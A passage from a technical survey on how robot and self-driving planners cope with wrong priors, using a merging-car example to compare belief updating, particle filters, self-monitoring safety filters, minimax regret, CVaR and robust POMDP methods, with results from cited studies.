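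The freeway task avoids most of this problem because the car sees other drivers whether or not it changes lanes. In the merging example, too, a car that assumes 40% of drivers are cooperative doesn't have to merge to see them slow down. But if drivers revealed their temperament only once a car began to move over, this car would never learn it because it would never move over. An optimistic car would keep merging, and the resulting unsafe events would soon give it evidence against its prior.

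### How many observations the car needs

In the merging example, the car merges when the odds that the driver is cooperative are above 4 to 1. Each failure to slow divides the odds by 8. If *p* is the assumed share of cooperative drivers, then

odds after n failures = [p / (1 − p)] / 8ⁿ

| Assumed share | Starting odds | After one failure | After two failures | Failures needed to stop the merge |
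|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 6.1 | 0.77 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 125 | 15.6 | 3 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 125,000 | 15,625 | 6 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | No number is enough |

An assumed share of 0.98 caused an unsafe rate of 40% because the car had only one observation. With a second, it would not have merged in front of a driver who failed to slow both times. Observation corrects even extreme confidence fairly quickly, since prior odds ten times higher require only about one more observation, but it can never correct a prior of exactly 1.

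Real observation sequences are mixed because aggressive drivers sometimes slow down. In the next table, the car receives a fixed number of independent observations without penalty before it decides. The true share of cooperative drivers is again 0.6.

| Observations | Correct prior: success rate | Correct prior: unsafe rate | Assumed 0.98: success rate | Assumed 0.98: unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
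| 1 | 54% | 8% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 1.6% | 59% | 14% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.3% | 58% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 57% | 1.1% | 60% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 59% | 0.03% | 60% | 0.25% |

The rates change unevenly because each observation records only whether the driver slows. With a prior of 0.98, for example, the car merges if the driver slows at least twice, whether it has observed the driver three times or four, and an aggressive driver is more likely to slow at least twice in four observations than in three.

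As observations accumulate, the wrong prior's effect on reward disappears sooner than its effect on safety. After three observations, the mean reward is 0.417 under the wrong prior and 0.425 under the correct one, a difference that few experiments would detect, but the unsafe rate is 13 times higher under the wrong prior. After ten observations it is still about seven times higher, although by then unsafe merges are rare under either prior.

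Ten independent observations are hard to get in traffic. A driver who has not slowed yet will probably still not have slowed three-quarters of a second later, so a second observation adds little information. The car also uses up road while it watches, and a gap may close while it waits. In the freeway simulation, what the car learns about one driver does not help it with the next. Hard braking after a merge is very informative, but the car observes it only after the unsafe event has happened.

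### When a filter forgets its starting point

A filter is the procedure that updates the belief. It is *stable* if the belief it produces from a wrong starting belief eventually matches the one it produces from the right starting belief. In their 2018 paper on wrong priors, Kara and Yüksel mention two ways this can happen. The system may mix so strongly that its starting state stops mattering, or the observations may reveal the state.

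Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review conditions for both routes. All of them require that the wrong starting belief not exclude anything that the right one allows. For the mixing route, the average distance between the two beliefs shrinks at every step by at least the factor

α = (1 − δ₁)(2 − δ₂)

if α is below 1. Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the same overlaps of next states and observations as in the earlier belief-error formula. A fixed temperament again makes δ₁ zero, so α is at least 1 and this route is closed.

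The other route does not require mixing. Kara and Yüksel call a system *one-step observable* if, for any continuous function of the hidden state, some score based on the observation alone has an average that matches the function as closely as desired. The merging example meets this condition. A score of 8/7 when the driver slows and −2/7 when the driver does not averages 1 for a cooperative driver and 0 for an aggressive one, so a long enough record separates them. If both kinds of driver slowed equally often, no score could do this, and the belief would stay at the prior.

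The freeway task is not one-step observable, because a single reading of position and speed gives no certain information about a driver's politeness. That information comes from how the driver moves over time, and some of it appears only when another car gets in the way. One-step observability guarantees that the filter's forecasts of the state converge, but not how quickly.

Both routes also assume that the planner's model is correct. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a filter that starts from exactly the right belief but uses a slightly wrong model. Their guarantee that the belief error stays bounded requires stronger mixing, because 4 − 3δ₂ replaces 2 − δ₂ in the mixing condition. If δ₂ is 0.5, δ₁ must exceed 0.6, compared with 1/3 when only the starting belief is wrong.

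### Values that a particle filter never generates

A particle filter only reweights and copies guesses drawn from the prior at the start, so it can never find a value outside the prior's support. It can also miss a value inside the support if the prior gives that value low probability.

If a set of values has prior probability *r* and the filter draws N particles, the chance that none falls in the set is (1 − r)ᴺ. Under a prior that treats the freeway parameters as independent, only about one driver in 390,000 is in the most aggressive fifth on all eight, so the chance that any of 5,000 particles describes such a driver is about 1.3%. If the parameters are really fully correlated, one driver in five is this aggressive. Bayes' rule with an exact belief could recover from the mistake because the prior probability is not zero, but the particle filter usually can't because it has no particles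 that describe such a driver.

Repeated updating makes the shortage worse. Each time the filter copies the particles that best fit the observations and drops the others, the number of different guesses can fall but cannot rise. Adding a little noise to the copies, as the 2017 freeway filter did, restores some variety. But the planner then treats a driver's fixed temperament as if it changed slowly, so some uncertainty about it always remains.

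The filter can also fail without the belief showing it. After each observation, the filter rescales the particles' weights to sum to one. If every particle predicted the observation badly, the least bad ones still end up with large weights, and the belief looks the same as it would after good predictions. The failure can be detected from a low total weight before rescaling, since that total measures how well the whole belief predicted the observation. Several research groups have built planners that use this kind of signal.

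### Planners that monitor their own predictions

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, add the reliability of the model to the list of hidden parameters. Their robot, a small quadcopter, has to fly past a walking person. It predicts the person's next movement *u* from a score Q(u), which is highest for walking straight to a known goal:

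P(u) ∝ exp(β · Q(u))

Fisac and colleagues use β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, whereas other researchers interpret it as how rational the person is. At β = 0 every movement is equally likely, and at high β the person almost always makes the highest-scoring one. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed movement.

Suppose that walking straight scores 1 point more than each of three sidesteps. The probability of a given sidestep is about 0.00005 with β = 10 (high confidence) and about 0.25 with β = 0.05 (low confidence). A single sidestep therefore raises the odds of low confidence by a factor of over 5,000, whereas a step straight ahead raises the odds of high confidence by a factor of only about four. As a result, the robot loses confidence much faster than it regains it. To let it recover at all, Fisac and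 colleagues also even out the belief slightly between updates, which gives old observations less weight.

This design guarantees a kind of grain of truth, because a low β allows every movement in the model, including a detour around an obstacle that the robot knows nothing about. The robot learns to trust its forecasts less, but it does not learn where the obstacle is.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a version that inferred β, its confidence in its model of the person, with two versions that fixed β at 0.05 and at 10. When the model was complete, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the fixed versions, which both came closer to the person.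 When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β was several seconds faster. The safety measure was the smallest distance to the person, so the experiment gives no collision rates, and the replayed people could not react to the robot.

The robot's confidence falls only after the person departs from the forecast. Until then, it may plan a path through the space the person is about to enter. In this study the quadcopter planned to fly at up to 0.25 metres per second and people walked at about 1 metre per second, so it had little chance of escaping after a late warning. The robot also estimates the risk of a whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1%, the total would be nearly 10%, but the robot would estimate 1% and accept the path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge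 that this method tends to underestimate risk, and rely on constant replanning to catch rising risks.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) apply a similar idea to robots that predict the future with a *world model*, a learned simulator that works on compressed camera images. A safety filter computes a safety value for the predicted next state and takes over from the robot's normal controller if the value is too low. If the world model is wrong, the safety value can be wrong too.

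The filter measures its error as the distance between each predicted state and the state it infers from the next image. It then draws a ball around its new prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value in the ball. A rule called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. The study's settings target a miss, meaning an error larger than the radius, in 20% of steps, so each miss raises the radius four times as much as each hit lowers it. At the start, when the filter has no past errors to use, it uses the largest permitted radius.

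In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. With the older filters, it hit an obstacle. One of these filters measured disagreement among several predictors, but the predictors agreed and were all wrong. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away in time. In a simulated robot arm task with artificial model errors, their filter had the highest success rate. The disagreement-based filter had fewer failures, but often stalled without finishing. On a real arm replaying recorded movements, with camera images ten steps out of date, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best older one.

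Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. In a 100-step run with the simulation's settings, this happens on at most 47% of steps with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the run resembles the calibration runs. Any one of those steps could cause an accident. The slippery car also needed enough room to turn after the first error appeared.

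Neither method can react to a difference between drivers before it affects their observed behavior. An aggressive driver and a cooperative one may cruise identically until a car moves in front of them, in which case the prediction error stays close to zero until the merge.

The merging example shows that monitoring adds most when the prior gives the truth zero probability. Suppose the car raises an alarm when it sees something that its belief made less than 5% likely. If the assumed cooperative share is 0.98, the predicted probability of one failure to slow is 11%, and of two in a row 2.3%. The alarm sounds after the second failure, but by then the ordinary belief update has already stopped the merge. If the assumed share is exactly 1, the probabilities are 10% and 1%, so the alarm again sounds after the second failure. In this case, Bayes' rule alone would never have stopped the car.

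A car could also keep a record across drivers. With an assumed share of 0.98, about 18 of 20 drivers should slow on the first observation, but the true average is about 12. If the prior were right, the chance of 12 or fewer slowing would be about one in a thousand, so 20 drivers are usually enough to reveal the error. By then, a car that decides after one observation of each driver will have made about eight unsafe merges.

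## Wider, more pessimistic and worst-case assumptions

If observation may correct a wrong prior too late, a designer can try to choose cautious assumptions before the run begins. People use the word "conservative" for at least four ways of doing this:

- A *wide prior* includes parameter values that do not occur.
- A *pessimistic prior* gives dangerous values more probability than they truly have.
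- A *least favourable prior* is the distribution under which even the best possible planner does worst.
- *Worst-case planning* needs no prior over the models. The designer lists the models that might be true, and the planner chooses the policy whose result is best under the least favourable model on the list.

These can lead to different actions from the same information. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested only the first on the freeway.

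### Why a wide prior need not be pessimistic

Widening a prior usually adds harmless values as well as dangerous ones. On the simulated freeway, when the car moves in front of a driver going the same speed, drivers who want longer time gaps brake harder. Suppose a merge is unsafe in front of every driver whose desired time gap exceeds some limit. The table gives the share of drivers that the planner expects to exceed the limit, for three possible limits.

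| Assumed time gaps (s) | Limit 1.8 s | Limit 1.5 s | Limit 1.2 s | Real drivers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 (true) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 35% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| 1.0 to 2.5 | 47% | 67% | 87% | 0% |
| 1.6 to 2.0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The prior from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds is pessimistic when unsafe drivers are a minority and optimistic when they are a majority. The prior from 1.6 to 2.0 seconds is pessimistic in every column but too narrow. Only the prior from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds is both wide and pessimistic for all three limits.

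Which side is dangerous depends on how fast the drivers arrive, however, so adding only timid drivers can also make a prior optimistic.

A pessimistic prior can also lead to an optimistic belief. In the merging example, 60% of drivers are cooperative and 40% are aggressive. Suppose the designer adds a reckless type who never slows, and assumes 50% cooperative, 10% aggressive and 40% reckless drivers. The assumed share of dangerous drivers is then 50%, above the true 40%. But if the driver slows, Bayes' rule eliminates the reckless type, and the belief that the driver is cooperative becomes 0.45/0.47, or 96%, when it should be 87%.

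At the usual penalty of 4, the car merges at either level of confidence. At a penalty of 9 it needs to be 90% sure, so a car with the correct prior gives up, while the car with the "pessimistic" prior merges and 8% of its runs are unsafe. The designer moved probability from the aggressive drivers who sometimes look cooperative to a dangerous type that the car could easily rule out. With only two types and a correct observation model, a pessimistic prior cannot make the car more confident than the correct prior would, because the odds of cooperation stay too low by the same factor after every observation.

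### The least favourable prior

A designer with no idea which prior is right can ask which one would be worst. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, treat the problem as a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent called nature. The planner chooses a policy to make the expected reward high, and nature chooses a prior to make it low, with neither seeing the other's choice.

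The game has a *value* if it makes no difference who has to commit first:

max over policies of (min over priors of U) = min over priors of (max over policies of U)

where U is the expected reward. When this holds and both sides have a best choice, the worst-case policy is an optimal policy for nature's worst prior. Worst-case planning is then a special case of Bayesian planning, with the least favourable prior as the assumed prior.

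In the merging example, the worst-case policy is never to merge, because any plan that ever merges loses reward on average with an aggressive driver, while never merging earns 0 with every driver. Every cooperative share from 0 to 8/17 (about 0.47) is a least favourable prior, because the best plan for any share in that range also earns 0.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an unrestricted opponent could simply choose a world in which all rewards are zero. They therefore concentrate on *regret*, the difference between what a planner earns and what it would have earned if it had known the true model. For the merging car, a planner that knows the driver's type earns 1 with a cooperative driver and 0 with an aggressive one, which gives these regrets:

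| Plan | Regret with a cooperative driver | Regret with an aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always merge | 0 | 4 |
| Merge only if the driver slows | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Never merge | 1 | 0 |

The best single plan by this measure is to merge only if the driver slows, which has a worst-case regret of 0.8. A car can reduce that by choosing at random. If it merges with probability *q* after the driver slows, and never otherwise, its regret is 1 − 0.9*q* with a cooperative driver and 0.8*q* with an aggressive one. The worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at *q* = 10/17 (about 59%), where it is 8/17, or about 0.47.

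The least favourable prior for regret is a cooperative share of 8/17, the threshold between merging after the driver slows and never merging. Both plans are optimal for that prior, yet each has a larger worst-case regret than the random mixture. More generally, Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that a designer who finds the least favourable prior and computes one optimal policy for it may not have found the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

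With the true share of 0.6, the rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Success rate | Unsafe rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prior | 54% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 32% | 4.7% | 0.13 |
| Largest worst-case reward | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The least favourable prior can be optimistic, because it makes the decision as hard as possible rather than making the drivers as dangerous as possible. For example, a prior probability of 8/17 (about 47%) that a driver is cooperative is optimistic on a road where only 30% of drivers are.

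### When a least favourable prior exists

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the games over reward and over regret have a value when the planner can randomise, there are finitely many models, states and actions, and the number of steps is fixed. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for regret to continuous parameters. The set of parameter values must be compact, which for a range of numbers means bounded and including its endpoints. Regret must also be bounded and change continuously with the parameters under every policy.

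The freeway's parameter ranges are compact, and a run can incur only a limited number of penalties. Continuity is again uncertain because the penalty for hard braking is abrupt, although random disturbances to each driver's acceleration may smooth out the jump on average.

Both proofs concern problems where the agent sees the state and is uncertain only about the model. They cover the freeway task only if the designer treats the drivers' temperaments as part of the unknown model.

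Kleine Buening and colleagues also divide regret into the part that would remain under the correct prior and the part caused by the wrong one. The freeway range test could not separate the two. For the car that assumes a 0.98 share of cooperative drivers and always merges, total regret is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A car with the correct prior would have a regret of 0.38, so the wrong prior accounts for the remaining 1.22.

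If the game between the planner and nature is scored only by the loss from using the wrong prior, it has no single value, because the outcome depends on who commits first. The planner can use the correct prior and lose nothing if nature commits first, but otherwise nature can usually choose a distribution for which the planner's policy is suboptimal. So no single prior can represent the worst case for misspecification.

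If an adversary may choose any distribution over models after seeing the policy, it can always do the most harm by putting all the probability on one model. Protecting a planner against every possible distribution of drivers is therefore the same as protecting it against every possible driver, however rare. To avoid that, a designer has to rule out some distributions.

Suppose a survey shows that the cooperative share is between 0.5 and 0.7. Merging after the driver slows earns at least 0.05 throughout that range, so it replaces never merging as the plan with the best worst case. With a wider range of 0.45 to 0.75, the car would again never merge. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest a related restriction, which limits nature's choice to priors that match the observed average of some statistic.

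### Computing the worst prior, and what it gains

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis repeat the game in rounds. In each round, the planner picks a policy at random according to a set of weights, nature chooses the prior that is worst for those weights, and the planner then raises the weight of each policy according to its reward under that prior. With rewards between −1 and 1, N policies and K rounds, the planner's average shortfall from the best fixed mixture is at most 2√(ln N / K). For three policies and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis conclude that the approach seems feasible for small problems, but that no useful procedure appears to exist for larger ones.

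Kleine Buening and colleagues use two newer methods. One searches for the worst prior by repeatedly cutting away some of the possible priors. In the merging example, it could start with a cooperative share of 0.5, where the best plan is to merge after the driver slows. That plan has more regret with aggressive drivers, so the worst prior must contain more of them, and the method discards every share above 0.5. If it then tries 0.25, the best plan is never to merge. That plan has more regret with cooperative drivers, so the method discards every share below 0.25. Further cuts converge on 0.47. With many models, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining priors with high probability, so 20 cuts leave at most about 0.03% of them.

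The cutting method needs the exact best policy for each prior it tries, which limits it to short problems. The other method adjusts the policy and the prior together in small steps, changing the policy so as to lower regret and the prior so as to raise it. It can handle longer problems, but it isn't guaranteed to find the solution for continuous families of priors.

In the simplest of the three kinds of problem tested, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior for each unknown probability was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8). This is close to uniform, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1, and its mean is 0.5, so it is not pessimistic about the rewards. Regret was highest when the agent had no reason to prefer either action at the start. With more actions or a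 higher discount factor, the worst prior became more concentrated, so the widest prior isn't generally the worst.

The second test used random problems with five steps and a finite list of models. With two models, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret (the minimax policy) had the same regret whichever model was true, as in the merging example. The authors then drew five sets of 16 models and compared the minimax policy with the best policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret, but an exact minimax policy can never have higher worst-case regret than another policy, because it is chosen to minimise that quantity.

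The third test is more informative. It used problems with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, and evaluated three policies on six distributions of problems, including the uniform distribution, the approximate worst prior, two mixtures of these, and a fixed problem called Chain from earlier research. The policy trained against the changing prior was the most robust across all six distributions. It was more robust than a policy trained only for the final worst prior, which supports the warning about best responses.

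None of these tests counted unsafe events. They support the claim that a planner can be less sensitive to its prior than one that assumes a uniform distribution. But lower regret alone doesn't show that a planner is safer, because it can come from more successes as well as fewer accidents.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A designer who finds worst-case planning too pessimistic can give bad outcomes extra weight without assuming the worst one will happen. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

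With the correct prior, the merging car earns −4 in the 8% of runs that end in an unsafe merge, 0 in the 38% in which it gives up, and 1 in the other 54%. The worst 20% of runs are the 8% with an unsafe merge and another 12% in which the car gives up, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is −4 × 0.08/0.2 = −1.6, although the mean reward over all runs is 0.22.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent definition that connects CVaR with priors. An opponent may change the probability of every outcome, but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. CVaR is the lowest expected reward that the opponent can cause:

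CVaR_α = min E[w · reward], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Here *w* is the factor by which the opponent changes the probability of an outcome. At α = 0.2, *w* can be at most 5, so the opponent raises the share of unsafe merges from 8% to 40% and the share of runs without a merge from 38% to 60%. No runs succeed, and the expected reward is again −1.6.

Suppose the opponent may change only the shares of the two driver types. It will raise the share of aggressive drivers from 0.4 to 0.4/α, up to a maximum of 1:

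| α | Aggressive share after reweighting | Value of merging if the driver slows | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 0.22 | Merge if the driver slows |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.05 | Merge if the driver slows |
| 0.5 | 80% | −0.46 | Never merge |
| 0.4 or less | 100% | −0.80 | Never merge |

The car stops merging when α falls below about 0.76. In this example, CVaR is a way to choose a pessimistic prior, and α sets how pessimistic it is. If the opponent may also change how often each type of driver slows, the car is slightly more cautious and stops merging at 0.78.

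The factor 1/α plays the same role as M, the largest ratio between the true density and the assumed one. If M is 2, the CVaR over driver types at α = 0.5 is a lower bound on the true expected reward of any policy, provided that the driver model is correct. Like the bound with M, this one fails if the prior leaves out some real drivers. CVaR therefore cannot make up for a prior that is too narrow, and a designer may need both a wider prior and a pessimistic objective.

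### A planner that optimises CVaR

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total reward of a run, so the opponent can change both the prior and the probabilities of chance events within the run. The two changes share one budget, which is a factor of 5 at α = 0.2. If the opponent makes the true kind of environment twice as likely, a factor of 2.5 remains for making unlucky events more likely.

Their algorithm adds this opponent to a tree search:

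1. The planner chooses an action in the simulation.
2. The opponent reweights the possible next states within its remaining budget.
3. The simulation draws the next state from the reweighted probabilities and divides the budget by the factor that the opponent used for that state.
4. The planner updates its belief about the environment and chooses again.

Because the opponent has infinitely many possible reweightings, the search starts with a few and gradually adds those that a statistical model of earlier simulations predicts will lower the reward most. The search also has to compute the planner's belief at every point in the tree, which rules out complicated priors.

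Rigter and colleagues tested the planners on a betting game and a driving task, running each planner 2,000 times. In the betting game, the player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is fixed but unknown, with a prior mean of 10/11. In the driving task, a car chooses a route over four types of road with unknown travel times. It earns 80 points for arriving, minus the time taken.

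| Objective | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: mean | Route: worst 3% | Route: worst 20% | Route: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the route test, the more cautious planners did much better in their worst runs but clearly worse on average. With α at 0.03, the average over the worst 3% of runs rose by 18 points and the overall mean fell by 21. In the betting game, the same setting left the player with almost exactly its starting money, so it hardly bet at all, even though the odds were probably very good. At α = 0.2, the gain over the ordinary planner in the worst 20% of betting runs was only about twice its standard error, so this result is less certain than the route test's.

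A simpler method, which replaced the unknown chance of winning with its average before planning, did badly because it underestimated repeated losses. If every round has a 10/11 chance of success, the probability of six losses in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior it is about one in 54, because a few games are very unfavourable from start to finish. At α = 0.03, the average of the method's worst runs was zero. The same problem applies to driver temperaments, because averaging a hidden parameter removes the connection between one bad event and the next, and a cautious planner needs to account for that connection.

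Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment from the planner's own prior in every run, so their experiment measures how much performance the planner loses by being cautious when its prior is correct. It doesn't show how much CVaR helps when the prior is wrong. The experiment measures harm as lost money or time, without a separate rate of unsafe outcomes.

### Planning over a set of models

Worst-case planning replaces the prior with a set of possible models and assigns no probabilities to them. A *robust POMDP* is a POMDP whose transition or observation probabilities are known only to lie within a given set. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that the usual robust approach guards only against uncertainty about the model. It still evaluates policies by their average reward within each model, so it can accept a risk of very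 poor outcomes if good outcomes offset them.

A robust problem has to specify whether nature chooses one model for the whole run or may choose a different one at each step. This determines how much the planner can learn. In the merging example, the driver's type was fixed, and watching the driver reduced the worst-case regret to 0.47. If nature may change the type after the car has watched, slowing is no evidence of how the driver will respond to a merge. The car's best policy is then to merge with probability 0.2 regardless of what it sees, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.8.

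The difference grows with more observation. After ten independent observations of a driver whose type is fixed, the smallest worst-case regret falls to about 0.01, but if the type can change just before the merge, it stays at 0.8 however long the car watches. Temperament stays fixed during a run, so a planner that allows it to change at every step loses most of the benefit of observation. Allowing such changes does often make the worst case easier to compute, because it can be computed one step at a time.

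*Hidden-model POMDPs* keep the model fixed. The true POMDP is one member of a known set, and the planner doesn't know which. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, published in 2025, Galesloot and colleagues look for one policy that performs well in all of them. The policy has a small, fixed amount of memory, so it can react differently to different histories without keeping a full belief. Their algorithm alternates between two tasks:

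1. It evaluates the current policy on the whole set and finds a model in which that policy does worst. A formal verification method makes this practical for large sets.
2. It adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that improves its result in that worst model.
3. It returns to the first task, because a different model may now be the worst.

Galesloot and colleagues report that their policies were more robust than those from the methods they compared against, and also performed better in models outside the set used for planning. Their approach could handle sets of more than 100,000 models, a large improvement in scale, but the policy still maximises worst-case reward. In the merging example, the algorithm would identify the aggressive driver as the worst case, reduce the chance of merging, and repeat this until the car never merged.

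More observation does not change that outcome. Suppose the car merges only if the driver slows in all ten observations. An aggressive driver does this about once in ten million times, but that is enough to make the expected reward with an aggressive driver very slightly negative. Never merging earns exactly zero, so a planner that maximizes the worst-case expected reward still never merges. A planner that uses a fixed set of models with no probabilities can therefore ignore almost conclusive evidence.

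### A pessimistic agent whose set of models shrinks

Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by using evidence to select which models to consider. Their 2020 paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describes an idealised agent that keeps a Bayesian belief over models of its world. At each step, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a level β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

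In the merging example, the agent merges only when the probability that the driver is cooperative exceeds β, because below that threshold the set also includes the aggressive model. Starting from the correct share of 0.6, that probability rises to 0.87 after the driver slows once, 0.97 after the second time and 0.993 after the third. An agent with β = 0.95 must therefore see the driver slow twice before merging, and one with β = 0.99 must see it three times, whereas the ordinary planner needed to see it only once.

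The rule also gives some protection against an optimistic prior. With an assumed share of 0.98, the ordinary car still merged after the driver failed to slow, because its belief in cooperation was 86%. At β = 0.95, a belief of 86% is low enough to bring the aggressive model back into the set, so a car using the rule does not merge. After one observation, its unsafe rate would be 8%, compared with 40% for the ordinary car. With an assumed share of exactly 1, the aggressive model never enters the set, so the rule makes no difference.

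A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it could remain stuck, as an agent with a dogmatic prior can. Cohen and Hutter let it sometimes hand control to a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of handing over control goes to zero. Under an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent is a mathematical ideal whose choices no real planner could compute in a complex world.

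This kind of safety does not require accurate probabilities. Suppose a car merges only when its model predicts at most a 5% risk of an unsafe event. If the model never underestimates the risk at the moment of decision, the true risk of each merge is also at most 5%. Overestimates, however large, only make the car miss merges that were within the limit. But the condition applies to predictions made after observation, and the example with reckless drivers shows that a pessimistic prior alone does not ensure it.

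### Whether caution leads to paralysis

The strongest practical objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much performance. Rigter's thesis describes how such a method can perform worse in the vast majority of cases in order to improve a very unlikely one. The car that never merges and the player who hardly ever bets are both examples.

Saghafian's *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, published in 2018, makes the degree of pessimism adjustable. The decision-maker has a set of possible models and scores each plan by a weighted average of its worst and best expected results:

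score = w · worst result + (1 − w) · best result

Setting w = 1 gives worst-case planning, and at w = 0 the planner assumes the best case. The set describes how much the decision-maker does not know, while the weight separately controls how cautious they want to be about it. Saghafian also derives a bound on how much reward can be lost to model ambiguity under this approach.

For the merging car, merging only if the driver slows earns 0.9 at best and −0.8 at worst, so its score is 0.9 − 1.7*w*, which is positive when *w* is below about 0.53. The car always merges when *w* is below 0.03, and merges only if the driver slows when *w* is between 0.03 and 0.53. These limits match the earlier thresholds of 0.97 and 0.47 for the assumed cooperative share, because with only two driver types *w* has the same effect as the assumed share of aggressive drivers. With more models, different plans can have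 different worst cases, so there may be no single prior that reproduces all the scores.

Data can make the choice of *w* matter less, although it cannot determine *w* or the penalty weight λ. If a survey limits the cooperative share to between 0.5 and 0.7, merging after the driver slows earns between 0.05 and 0.39 on average. Always merging loses reward throughout that range and never merging earns zero, so for every *w* from 0 to 1, the car merges after the driver slows.

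## Results from benchmarks, aircraft, medicine and robots

The freeway planners performed well when drivers varied less than the planners assumed, and badly when drivers varied more. The closest results from other fields mostly concern wrong models of a sensor or of another agent's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about priors. They show how much error a policy can tolerate and whether errors in one direction are more harmful than errors in the other.

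### Measuring how much error a policy tolerates

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate how wrong the planner's observation probabilities can be before a finished policy loses more than a chosen amount of value. For a given distance δ, they consider every sensor whose probabilities differ from the planner's by at most δ. If a sensor is right 85% of the time in the planner's model, then at δ = 0.1 the real figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Observations that the model rules out stay impossible. They then find the largest δ at which the loss stays within the limit even with the worst of these sensors.

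Their method has four steps:

1. Write the policy as a *finite-state controller*, a diagram in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to the next node.
2. Combine the controller with the POMDP. The controller fixes every action, so only chance remains and the policy's value is easy to compute.
3. Choose a trial δ, let every observation probability move by up to that amount, and find the lowest value the policy can have.
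4. If the loss is acceptable, try a larger δ. If not, try a smaller one, halving the remaining range each time.

The search works because a larger δ only adds sensors to the set, so the worst case cannot improve. After 24 halvings of the initial range, 0 to 1, the search locates the answer to within one ten-millionth.

Kraske and colleagues solve the problem for errors that stay the same throughout the run and, more pessimistically, for errors that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The second version handled a model with 1.5 million combined states in about half an hour, but the first failed on a version of Tiger with 14 states.

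### Tiger and RockSample

Kraske and colleagues applied the method to three standard problems. In Tiger, the agent's hearing is again right 85% of the time. In Baby, a caregiver decides when to feed a baby whose crying is an unreliable sign of hunger. In RockSample, a rover on a grid decides which rocks to sample, using a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. The table gives the error in the observation probabilities that can cause each loss of value.

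| Loss of value | Tiger | Baby | RockSample(5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | Cannot happen |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 0.4980 | Cannot happen |

An error of 1.5 percentage points can reduce the value by a quarter in Tiger, while the same loss in RockSample requires an error of 71 points.

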